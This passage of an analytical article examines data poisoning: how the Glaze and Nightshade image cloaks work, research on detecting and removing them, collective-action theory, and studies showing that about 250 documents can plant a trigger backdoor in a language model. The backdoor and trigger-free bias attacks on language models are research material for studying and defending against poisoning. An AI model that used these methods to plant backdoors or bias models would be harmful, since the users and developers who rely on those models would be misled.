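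Most artists in the study accepted visible changes to their pictures. More than 92% were willing to post pictures with cloaks of the strength used in the tests, and 32.8% would have accepted cloaks four times as strong, which are easy to see. Over 80% were already using cruder methods, such as watermarks and low-resolution copies. MediaNama (2024) reports that Nightshade's makers caution that its changes show up most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

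Established artists are harder to protect because people have already copied much of their work. When the researchers cloaked only a quarter of an artist's pictures, 87.2% of ratings still called the protection successful. But that result applies to someone who fine-tunes on a mixture of old and new work. A copyist who uses only pictures from before Glaze existed is unaffected. The Glaze Project also says that Glaze does little for styles that a general-purpose generator can already imitate, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime, and that it is "not a permanent solution".

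Glaze has a big advantage over most kinds of poisoning, including Nightshade, because one artist can control most or all of the training data. Anyone copying an artist's style needs that artist's pictures, and there may be only a few dozen of them.

### How Nightshade changes what a word means

Nightshade targets the base model, the general-purpose generator that a company trains once and offers to everyone. It targets a picture's subject rather than its style. In *Nightshade* (2023), published by a security conference in 2024, Shan, Ding and colleagues call this a prompt-specific attack because it corrupts the model's response to one word or phrase.

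Suppose an attacker wants the word "dog" to produce pictures of cats. The crude way is to post pictures of cats with "dog" in the caption. Shawn Shan, the lead author on both papers, told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that this works in principle but is easy to catch, because people and many automated systems can detect that the caption is wrong.

Nightshade begins with an ordinary photograph of a dog and a truthful caption. It then needs a cat to aim at, and gets one by asking a clean generator for "a photo of cat". The researchers call the result an anchor image. The search for the cloak is almost the same as in Glaze:

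$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(a)\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<p$$

Here $x$ is the photograph of the dog, $a$ is the anchor image of the cat, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Glaze's cloak doesn't change the subject because its target is the same picture in another style, but Nightshade's target is a different animal, so its cloak changes the features that represent the subject.

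The finished picture still looks like a dog and has a caption that describes a dog, so a person checking the pair finds nothing wrong. But its features are close to those of a cat, so training on it moves $G$'s prediction for "dog" closer to a cat. One such picture makes almost no difference, but if a developer trains on enough of them, a user who types "dog" gets a cat.

The anchor comes from a generator because real photographs of cats vary a great deal. A cat asleep on a sofa and a cat half hidden in grass would shift the model's concept of "dog" in slightly different directions. A generator's pictures of a plain "cat" are much more alike, so the poisoned images all shift the concept the same way. This matters because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones. If training simply averaged the features of every picture with the same caption, 100 poisoned pictures among 2,000 clean ones would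 move "dog" less than 5% of the way to "cat". The Nightshade paper argues that poisoned pictures can have much more influence than their share of the data if each one causes a large adjustment and the adjustments are all in a consistent direction.

### Concept sparsity

Conventional poisoning attacks seem impractical against image generators because the training sets are so large. According to the Nightshade paper, these attacks typically need poisoned images to make up nearly 20% of the training set. For a set of 600 million images, that would be about 120 million.

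The paper's answer is concept sparsity, which means that even a huge dataset contains relatively few examples of any one thing. The researchers counted how often concepts appeared in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million image-text pairs that developers have used to train image generators. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. An attacker who wants to spoil only one of these concepts competes mainly with that concept's images, a set at least 2,500 times smaller than the full dataset.

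This is a good argument, and it explains why a narrow attack takes so much less effort than an indiscriminate one. But the 240,000 figure makes the attack look a little easier than it is. A generator also learns about dogs from captions that say "puppy" or "labrador", so the number of relevant clean images can be much higher than a count of one word suggests. To account for this, the researchers also counted by meaning, and the distribution was still very uneven. Sparsity also doesn't show how many poisoned images are enough. That depends on how potent each one is, which the team had to measure.

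### Nightshade's experiments

The researchers attacked four generators. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on 1 million image-text pairs. The others were Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL (a larger successor) and DeepFloyd, which other organisations had already trained on hundreds of millions of images. The researchers continued training these three on another 100,000 clean pairs mixed with poisoned ones. They used existing models because the study needed many poisoned models, and training Stable Diffusion from scratch had cost about $600,000, according to the Glaze paper.

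To measure the attack's success, Nightshade's makers prompted each poisoned model with the targeted concept and used CLIP to classify the pictures. They also asked people whether the pictures matched the prompt. The concepts included objects such as dogs, cars and hats, and art styles such as fantasy art.

The crude attack put wrong captions on unaltered pictures. About 500 of these samples were enough to seriously damage the small model trained from scratch. On SDXL, 500 made no obvious difference, but 1,000 did. Nightshade took control of a concept in SDXL with fewer than 100 poisoned images.

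People usually quote that last figure, and it's easy to misread. In the experiment, the poisoned images were added to only 100,000 new clean image-caption pairs. A concept that appears in 0.04% of captions would turn up in about 40 of them, so 100 poisoned images could outnumber the new clean ones by more than two to one. SDXL had seen many more clean examples in its original training, which makes it notable that so little poison could override them. But a developer who updates a model with 100 million new images would also add about 40,000 clean examples of the concept, so the result does not mean that 100 pictures on the web would change what the next commercial generator draws.

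Another of the team's experiments gives a better idea of what a larger attack would take. They added clean images of a concept to the model trained from scratch and measured how much more poison the attack then needed. The amount rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, averaging about 2% of that number. For a concept with 240,000 clean images, that comes to 4,800 poisoned images. This figure is only a rough guide because it extrapolates far beyond a small model, but it agrees with what Zhao told MIT Technology Review in 2023. He said that attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger models, according to AIPressRoom's copy of the article, *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*.

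The damage also spread beyond the chosen word. When the team poisoned "dog" in SDXL, the model also produced wrong images for related words such as "puppy" and "wolf", although no poisoned caption had mentioned them. When they poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on "a dragon" and on the name of Michael Whelan, a fantasy illustrator. Images for unrelated prompts changed very little. This pattern makes sense because a generator represents words with similar meanings in similar ways, so changing one affects the others. It also makes the attack harder to undo, since blocking or repairing a single word isn't enough.

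Separate attacks can coexist in the same model. The team poisoned "dog" and "fantasy art" together, and both attacks worked. After the team had attacked about 250 different concepts, SDXL produced poor images even for prompts that nobody had attacked. By standard measures of image quality and fit to the prompt, it was worse than an image generator from 2017. Zhao calls this general breakdown "model implosion" in a lecture that University of Chicago Magazine describes.

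This result matters most to people who want to ruin AI image generators altogether, but it took 25,000 poisoned images, 100 for each of 250 concepts. If the team mixed these with 100,000 clean pairs, as in the other SDXL tests, poison made up 20% of the training data, the same share the paper gives for conventional attacks. So Nightshade needs far fewer poisoned images to spoil one concept, but the experiment doesn't show that it can cause general breakdown with only a small amount of poison.

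### What the tests left out

In these experiments, the researchers made the poisoned images, put them directly into the training data and trained the model themselves, so the main results assume that the images reach training intact. On the web, a crawler first has to find an image, and the developer's filters have to keep it. The researchers tested some possible defences separately and found them weak, but outside researchers have since had more success at detecting and removing both cloaks.

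The poisoned images in the tests were also perfectly coordinated, with every picture of a dog shifted towards a cat. Thousands of artists who have never met can't easily arrange this, and if some artists' dogs became cats while others' became teapots, the effects would partly cancel. The software addresses this to some extent. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* explains that each image poisons a single concept, and that the attack is strongest when all images of a concept change in the same way, for example when every car looks like a cow to the AI model. But artists draw different subjects and may describe the same one in different words, so even with many users, most concepts could receive very little poison.

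Many artists apply both tools to the same picture. Nightshade's makers had not fully tested the combination when they released it, and according to the guide, the two tools interfere slightly with each other. The 100-image result came from Nightshade alone.

A cloak exploits the quirks of one feature extractor, so it may work less well if a company uses a different one. The makers' results are fairly encouraging for artists. Glaze still got success ratings above 90% when the copyist's extractor differed from the one used for the cloak. Nightshade was less effective when the attacker and the developer used different models, but it still succeeded most of the time. However, these tests covered only a few open models from 2023 or earlier, whose extractors may well have similar weaknesses. Shan's doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem* (2025), presents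 Nightshade results for the same four generators.

Some companies now build image generation into large multimodal models, which handle text and images together and may represent pictures quite differently from earlier generators. That could affect how well Glaze and Nightshade work. In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, the computer scientist Micah Goldblum, who has built similar cloaks, says that changes to future models could make the tools obsolete, particularly if the models work more like the human brain. A model that processed pictures as people do would not be affected by changes that people can't see.

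Developers also increasingly use software to write new captions for their training images, because the text on web pages is often poor. Nightshade's poison still works if the software correctly describes a poisoned picture as a dog, but if the cloak fools the software into writing "cat", the caption matches the false features and the pair does the generator little harm. The makers found that a captioning model described Glazed pictures correctly, but that doesn't settle the matter for Nightshade, because Glaze leaves the subject of a picture alone.

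Only the company that trains a commercial image generator could run the decisive test, which would be to poison the training data of a current model and compare the result with a clean version. The existing experiments are strong evidence that image generators of 2022 and 2023 were vulnerable in principle, but much weaker evidence about the ones people use in late 2026.

### Downloads, aims and damage to commercial models

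Artists took up the tools quickly. Glaze had more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023. VentureBeat reported that Nightshade reached 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and that Glaze had 2.2 million by then. By 2025 the two had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge. The team still offers both, and The Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* lists a recent version of Glaze that supports newer graphics cards.

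Downloads are a poor measure of how many poisoned images are online. One artist may download several versions, and another may try the program once and give up because it is slow. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who told Scientific American that clients had left her waiting list to use AI-generated images instead, runs every new picture through both tools, but says a single image can take hours. She can sometimes see the changes, which she calls a "necessary sacrifice". There is no public count of cloaked images online, or of how many have ended up in a training set.

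The makers say they want to raise the cost of using unlicensed pictures, which is easier than breaking a model. Zhao told the podcast Big Brains that Nightshade should give "a little bit of teeth to copyright", and Shan told Keegan that artists also win if a company detects the poisoned images and throws them away, because the artists didn't want the company to train on them in the first place. But if the company can remove the cloak and train on the picture anyway, the artist achieves nothing beyond causing some extra work. And if detection is cheap, it adds little to the cost of unlicensed data. The evidence that Nightshade achieves its stated purpose is indirect, because the makers' experiments measured how badly poisoned models draw, not what the poison costs a developer or whether it makes anyone buy a licence.

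No one has publicly confirmed that Glaze or Nightshade damaged a commercial image generator. Shortly after Nightshade's release, Zhao told VentureBeat that the team had not heard from OpenAI, Midjourney, Stability AI or other model makers, and didn't expect to. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, since they have little reason to announce that artists had damaged their models or that they were spending money to prevent it. But a general breakdown like the one in the SDXL experiment would be hard to hide from millions of customers, and it has not happened. Subtler damage, such as slightly worse images of one unusual subject, could have occurred without anyone tracing it to either tool.

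## Tests of whether image cloaks can be removed

An artist has to choose a cloak before publishing a picture, but anyone who downloads the picture can decide later how to process it. If someone finds a way to remove the cloak a year from now, it will work on every copy already downloaded, and the artist can't update those copies. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that this puts artists at a permanent disadvantage, because a cloak would have to withstand every method invented later. The Glaze Project also warns that a future algorithm could expose art that Glaze once protected. The two teams disagree about how much protection cloaks still give and whether imperfect protection is worth having.

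### Simple processing and style mimicry

IMPRESS, from 2023, was the first removal method designed for style cloaks. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. A cloaked picture changes more when rebuilt than a clean one, so IMPRESS adjusts the pixels to reduce that change, on the assumption that this also removes the cloak.

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), Shan, Wu and colleagues on the Glaze team point out that the developers of IMPRESS had concentrated on artists such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles image generators already know. When the Glaze team ran the IMPRESS code on the work of two living artists, the imitations still had obvious flaws. The team also objects to measuring success with CLIP, an image-scoring model, because CLIP will classify even a very bad cubist painting as cubism. This criticism is fair, although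 the original Glaze paper had used CLIP in the same way. The reply relied on sample pictures for four artists, without any ratings.

Hönig and colleagues avoided both problems by including contemporary artists and relying on human judgement. They tested version 1.1.1 of Glaze and two other cloaks, Mist, which also protects style, and Anti-DreamBooth, which is meant to prevent fake pictures of a particular person. They did not test Nightshade. They used the strongest setting to cloak 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They then tried four ways of getting round the cloaks, most of which only processed the pictures with existing software before training. The most effective disrupts a picture's fine detail and uses an AI model to fill it in again.

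The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the processed pictures and used it to generate new ones in each artist's style. Paid online workers compared each result with an imitation from a model trained on the same artist's uncloaked work. They judged which picture looked better and, in a separate study, which was closer to the artist's style. Workers would have preferred the imitation from cloaked art about 50% of the time if processing had completely removed the cloak's effect, and almost never if the cloak still worked perfectly.

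With the best method, the figure for the typical artist was above 40% for all three cloaks. The method worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the Glaze team's main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply here. Glaze was also weaker than expected when nobody tried to remove it. Workers preferred the imitation from Glazed art 30% of the time, whereas the Glaze paper's results implied at most 10%. This is probably because Hönig and colleagues used slightly different fine-tuning software. If so, a copyist could get past some of the protection by accident.

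Ten artists is a small sample, and the protection varied a lot from one to another. Online workers may also miss flaws that an artist would notice. The researchers wanted artists as judges, but most they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' limitations. They argue that ordinary people's opinions matter because they buy art, which is reasonable if the main worry is lost sales. They also report that a copyist who tries all four methods and keeps the best picture does better than one who starts from uncloaked art, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it compares four attempts with one.

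### The makers' reply

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze team about their results before publishing, and the team released Glaze 2.1 in response. The team confirmed that the best method significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. But it objected that the method destroys the art along with the cloak, like firing many small pellets at a picture and having an AI model fill in the holes, and that the damage is worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast art. The team later added that its first tests had used its own version of the method, and that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better pictures.

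Hönig and colleagues also tried their method on Glaze 2.0 and found that the cloak still allowed almost perfect mimicry. However, they tested only one artist, who draws cartoons, and the Glaze team says cartoons are among the styles most vulnerable to this method, so the result doesn't show how often Glaze 2.0 fails. Version 2.1 has had less scrutiny. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a removal model trained on pictures cloaked with that version and reports promising results.

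The Glaze team argues more broadly that imperfect security can still be valuable. It compares Glaze to antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters, which people find useful even though they sometimes fail, and says that artists will update their tools and cloak their pictures again. Hönig and colleagues worry that a false sense of security will lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

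The comparison with spam filters only partly works, because old spam matters little once a filter is updated, but updating a cloak doesn't protect pictures that are already published. A copyist needs only about 20 pictures, and an established artist has probably published more than that. The worry about false security applies only to artists who could keep their work offline, and many have to post it to find clients. For those artists, Glaze is probably better than nothing, because the 30% figure suggests that it still hinders a copyist who doesn't try to remove it. It does much less against one who processes 20 pictures first.

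### Learning to recognise a cloak

A copyist usually knows which pictures to clean, but a company with billions of pictures has to find the cloaked ones first. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at a security conference, describes a tool of the same name that both finds cloaked pictures and removes the cloaks. Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, so the researchers could run such tools on ordinary pictures to get cloaked examples, which they used to train a neural network to reproduce only the cloak. If the network finds a strong enough pattern in a new picture, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the pattern. The Glaze Project keeps Glaze's source code private to make attacks harder, but this is little help against LightShed, which learns from the tools' output.

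LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it removed the cloaks effectively and works against Glaze. This is the most direct evidence that a trainer could defeat Nightshade. The researchers say they want to encourage better protection, and according to the LightShed project page, the code is available only on request and for research. The Glaze Project lists IMPRESS and the method from Hönig and colleagues as known attacks on Glaze, but does not list LightShed.

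In a later test, LightShed seems much worse at detecting Glaze than Nightshade. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, ran LightShed without retraining it and reported that it detected 93.8% of Nightshade images and 50% of Glaze images. Their main collection had nine artworks, each in four versions: clean, Glazed, Nightshaded, and treated with Nightshade and then Glaze.

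Those percentages can't come from nine artworks, since four out of nine is 44% and five is 56%. They almost certainly come from another experiment in the same paper, which used 288 artificial images. The researchers combined six kinds of noise, six spatial patterns and eight strengths, and laid each combination over the same clean picture. That makes 48 images for each kind of noise, and 45 out of 48 is 93.8%, while 24 is 50%. If so, the 50% figure is an average over strong and very faint traces of Glaze on one picture, so it doesn't mean that half of all Glazed artworks would escape detection. It is also inconsistent with the paper's statement elsewhere that LightShed detected noise derived from Glaze in nearly all cases.

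Martin and colleagues found that the cloaks follow the edges and shading of the picture, which helps to hide them from people but gives them a regular structure that a neural network can learn. In the artificial images, LightShed detected the combination of Nightshade and Glaze every time. Artists who apply both tools for extra protection may therefore be making the cloaks easier to detect.

### Ordinary image-editing models

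By early 2026, removing a protective change no longer required special software. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, used ordinary image-to-image models, which edit a picture according to a written instruction. These models have learned what clean pictures look like, so they tend to leave out faint added patterns. The researchers ran eight case studies on six protection schemes. The six did not include Glaze or Nightshade, and only one of them, Mist, is a style cloak.

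| Scheme and purpose | What the researchers measured | Before and after processing |
|---|---|---|
| Mist, protects an artist's style | Imitations for which CLIP ranked the right artist in its top three | 1.3% and 74.6% |
| UnGANable, prevents fake edits of a face | Reconstructed faces that matched the real person | 0% and 77.8% |
| SIREN, shows whether a model trained on certain pictures | Generated pictures traced to the marked originals | 100% and 1.6% |
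| PRC, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% and 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% and 68.1% |
| VINE, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% and 87.8% |

The results vary more than the paper's title suggests. VINE mostly survived, probably because it puts its mark in broad, gradual changes rather than fine detail, although an even simpler edit defeated it. Pleimling and colleagues suggest that future schemes should build on the idea of using broad, gradual changes. They also tried to strengthen UnGANable and SIREN by including the image-editing model when generating the protection, but the model still removed most of it.

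The Mist result in the table relies on CLIP and comes from only 19 protected pictures in the style of Van Gogh, so the researchers also asked people to judge pictures of cats generated from Mist-protected images. When GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, had first processed the protected images, people rated most of the resulting cats as better depictions than cats generated from images that had never been cloaked. This suggests that GPT-4o was redrawing the images, not just removing the cloaks. Redrawing may not matter to someone who only wants a picture of a cat, but it could erase the quirks that a copyist wants to imitate.

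LightShed did badly in the same study, even when trained specifically on Mist. Participants preferred pictures from clean images to those from images LightShed had processed more than 85% of the time, so its success against Nightshade may not carry over to every cloak. But the study had only 21 participants, and they didn't rate the quality of pictures from clean images significantly higher than that of pictures from images that still had the Mist cloak. If the cloak made so little difference, the study isn't a very sensitive test of removing it.

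### Whether a company would pay for cleaning

Cleaning every picture in a large training set would be expensive. Pleimling and colleagues spent about $73 on GPT-4o, apparently for a few hundred pictures, or roughly 20 cents each. At that price, cleaning a billion pictures would cost around $200 million. A company that ran its own model would pay much less, but it would still alter a huge number of good pictures to fix a few bad ones.

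It would make more sense to scan everything with a small detector and deal only with the pictures it flags. As the Nightshade paper points out, any such detector has to scale to millions or billions of images, but developers already run software over whole collections for other reasons, such as filtering out unattractive pictures, so one more check is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. False alarms wouldn't matter much either. If the detector wrongly flagged one clean picture in a thousand, a company would lose a million pictures out of a billion.

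The company would then have to clean the flagged pictures or delete them. Deletion will usually be the better choice because a single picture adds very little to a general-purpose generator. Cleaning may also be legally risky. American law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work, and Shan and colleagues ask whether this covers removing Glaze. If companies delete the pictures, Nightshade keeps the art out of training, as its makers want, but does not damage the model.

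Developers haven't said which they do. OpenAI has called the use of these tools "abuse", according to 80 Level's *OpenAI describes artists use of Glaze Nightshade as abuse*. The word suggests the company dislikes the tools, but it isn't evidence that they have harmed its models.

### What the mimicry tests imply for Nightshade

Tests on style mimicry are only indirect evidence about Nightshade, but the cloak they test works in much the same way as Nightshade's, so processing that disrupts one will probably disrupt the other. Nightshade might even be easier to neutralise. Someone copying an artist's style needs to recover the brushwork, which removing the cloak can destroy, but a company teaching a model about dogs only needs the picture to register as a dog again.

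Removal also doesn't have to be complete to make an attack impractical. The Nightshade experiments suggest that an attack on a concept with 240,000 clean images would take roughly 4,800 poisoned ones. If a filter caught 90% of them, attackers would have to get 48,000 into the company's crawl. If it caught 99.98%, as LightShed did in the laboratory, they would need 24 million, or 100 times the number of clean images. A filter would probably catch a smaller share on real web pages, where some images would be made with new versions of the tool and some would be resized or compressed by websites. But that share could be much smaller and the attack would still be impractical.

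Nightshade does have one advantage over Glaze. A copyist who gets a bad result from Glazed pictures can quickly process them differently and try again, but a company that trains a base model on undetected poison may have to pay for much of the training twice. Nightshade is therefore most dangerous just after its makers change it, before anyone has trained a detector on the new version.

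## How many people or documents it takes to change a model

The Nightshade experiments measured how much poisoned data it took to corrupt a few image generators. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a more general theory of how large a group must be to change what a model learns. They had in mind freelancers and other platform users who want better treatment, and they call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". But the mathematics doesn't depend on the group's motive, so it applies to protest sabotage too.

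### A group that alters its data by a shared rule

In the theory, a company trains a classifier on one record from each person. A fraction $\alpha$ of those people form a group and alter their records by the same rule. The company then learns from a mixture:

$$P=\alpha P^{*}+(1-\alpha)P_0$$

$P_0$ is the distribution of ordinary records and $P^{*}$ is that of altered ones. Suppose some freelancers want a job platform to tag them as web developers. Each freelancer adds the same unusual symbol to a résumé and labels the résumé "web developer". The group succeeds if the trained classifier then applies that label to any résumé containing the symbol. In security terms, this is a backdoor and the symbol is the trigger.

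Hardt and colleagues prove a minimum for the group's success. The formula below is from their 2024 revision, which corrects a mistake in the first version:

$$S(\alpha)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta+\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\cdot\xi$$

$S(\alpha)$ is the share of ordinary résumés that would get the target label if someone added the symbol to them. The fraction $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the number of non-members per member. $\xi$ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol. $\Delta$ measures how far the target label trails the most likely label among ordinary résumés with the symbol, and is 1 at worst. $\epsilon$ measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one, from 0 for a perfect classifier up to 0.5.

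Take a group of one person in 1,000 and a symbol that appears in one ordinary résumé in 10,000. Assume the worst case for $\Delta$ and a perfect classifier:

$$S\ \ge\ 1-\frac{0.999}{0.001}\times 1\times 0.0001\ \approx\ 0.90$$

In a population of 10 million, the group's 10,000 members all pair the symbol with "web developer", while only about 1,000 other people happen to use it. The classifier learns the group's rule because its members outnumber the other users ten to one. With a somewhat worse classifier ($\epsilon=0.1$), the guarantee falls to about 87.5%.

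The same formula shows why general damage is so much harder. Suppose the members add no symbol and just mislabel ordinary résumés, hoping the classifier will mislabel everyone's. Every record now carries the "signal", so $\xi=1$. If the other labels are consistent, the formula does not guarantee any effect until the group makes up more than half the population. That threshold is realistic, because a good classifier follows the majority when similar résumés have conflicting labels.

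Between these extremes, a group can target a single subject. Its altered examples then have to outweigh only the clean examples of that subject, which helps explain why Nightshade corrupted a single concept in one test with fewer than 100 images.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They fine-tuned a small language model to predict which of ten computing skills each person had, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes altering their résumés. When members could change both the text and the label, the group reliably controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

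Members who could change only the text had a harder time. The text-only method used only people who already had the target label, and it required about 10% of them, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset depending on the skill. Even then, the group could get the target skill onto the model's list of predictions but could not reliably make it the top one.

People who publish web pages are closer to the stronger position, because they control both the "features" and the "label". A language model learns to predict the next word (the label) from the words before it (the features), and the author of a page writes both. An artist who posts a captioned picture also controls both.

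Longer training made the groups more successful, as the theory predicts, because a better-trained model picks up rare patterns more accurately. Developers therefore can't count on better training alone to make this kind of manipulation harder. The experiment measured only how the model responded to the planted symbol. It did not test whether 125 people could make the model worse at reading everyone else's résumés, and the theory suggests they couldn't.

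### Strikes, threats and free riders

Vincent and colleagues say a group exerts data leverage when it uses its data to harm a company's technology or help a competitor's, or threatens to do so. For example, a group can corrupt its data or withhold it in a data strike.

A small data strike usually changes a model much less than small-scale poisoning does. If 125 of the 25,000 people in the résumé training set had withdrawn their data, the model would still have learned from 99.5% of the data and probably performed about as well. Poisoning lets the same 125 people add a pattern that nobody else's data contradicts. A strike works better when the strikers have something the company can't get elsewhere, such as one artist's style or answers to rare technical questions.

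Threats need to be credible, and theory may help groups make credible ones. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives a version of the guarantee that a group can compute from its own members' data, without seeing the company's. A group could use it to check whether it was large enough before acting. But the guarantee covers only planted signals, so it would not support a threat to ruin a whole model.

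Groups also have to persuade people to join. In a simple economic model from Hardt and colleagues, taking part costs each member $c$, and people who stay out still get a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

$$S(\alpha)>\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the cost of joining is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group's success has to exceed 0.4 before anyone has a selfish reason to join. When protesters make a chatbot worse, everyone who wanted that benefits equally, whether or not they helped. Outsiders' share of the benefit, $\gamma$, is then close to 1, and no realistic level of success gives anyone a selfish reason to join. People who poison data anyway presumably do it for other reasons, such as anger, principle or fun. Those motives may sustain a community of pranksters, but they are a weak basis for recruiting the huge numbers that general damage would require.

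### Groups that act at the same time

AI's opponents belong to different groups with different rules. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when separate groups try to influence the same language model. Two groups that each succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could fall to nearly 25% when both acted at the same time.

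*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives a theoretical framework for several groups trying to influence the same model, where the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims align. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives limits for groups whose members follow the agreed rule imperfectly, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives statistical guarantees for several groups. These papers mostly concern classifiers and groups with definite goals, so they are only a rough guide to what a loosely organized movement could do to a chatbot.

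Even if any wrong answer counts as damage, saboteurs need to coordinate on one, because accurate sources agree with one another without any organisation. Suppose a fact appears correctly on 100 pages and protesters publish 150 false versions. If all 150 give the same wrong answer, it outnumbers the correct one. If they give 150 different wrong answers, the correct answer is still by far the most common and the model will probably learn it.

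Companies can also make small groups less effective. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action when a company trains with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect the model. This limit should weaken small groups most, since they rely on a few unusual records having a large effect.

### The cost of poisoning a web dataset

The theory assumes that the group's data gets into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten popular datasets to find out how hard that is. They calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image-text collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

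The price was so low because the collections' publishers distributed lists of web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. Each developer downloaded whatever was at those addresses at the time. Some addresses had lapsed and were for sale, and whoever bought them could change the pictures that later developers received, even though the list stayed the same.

The $60 figure is strong evidence that money wasn't the main obstacle in 2023, but it isn't a current price. Carlini and colleagues supplied a fix that lets the most popular download program check whether files have changed. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The $60 covered only access to the data, and whether 0.01% of the data is enough to change a model depends on what the attacker wants it to do.

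Their paper also covered Wikipedia, where someone could time false edits to appear in the copy that developers download. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus. It instead examines text that members of the public post on many ordinary websites. This is a more realistic route for protesters, who may have no money but can write comments and run their own websites.

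### Poisoning a fixed share of pretraining data

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested shares from 0.1% down to 0.0001% on models with up to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One attack planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger. With 0.001% of the data poisoned, the backdoor still worked after post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a raw model into an assistant.

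Another attack in the same study needed no trigger. It biased the model towards one side of a comparison, such as one product over another, for any user who asked about it. This is closer to what protesters want, because ordinary users would see the result. But the attack changed answers on a few chosen subjects and did not make the model less capable in general.

Even a small percentage of a commercial model's training data is a large number of documents. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, or 15 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Even 0.001% is 150,000 documents. If attackers always needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, larger models would be safer, because attackers would need more poisoned documents as the training data grew.

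### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that this was wrong for at least some backdoors. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained some of the smaller sizes on half or double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

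The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output had noticeably broken down. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

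In another experiment, researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These results fit the theory well, because an artificial trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so $\xi$ is close to zero and even a tiny group can succeed. Adding clean text doesn't weaken the association, since none of it shows the trigger followed by something else. The model still needs enough examples to learn the association, which is probably why 100 documents failed. Hardt and colleagues also cite an earlier proof by Manoj and Blum that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor in a simple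 classifier, if the classifier has enough capacity to memorise them.

Changing the largest commercial models might take more than 250 documents. A 15-trillion-token corpus is nearly 60 times the size of the largest in the study. The number of documents needed showed no upward trend across a twentyfold range, which is good evidence that it wouldn't rise anywhere near sixtyfold, but it might rise somewhat. More complicated behaviour may also take more examples, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge.

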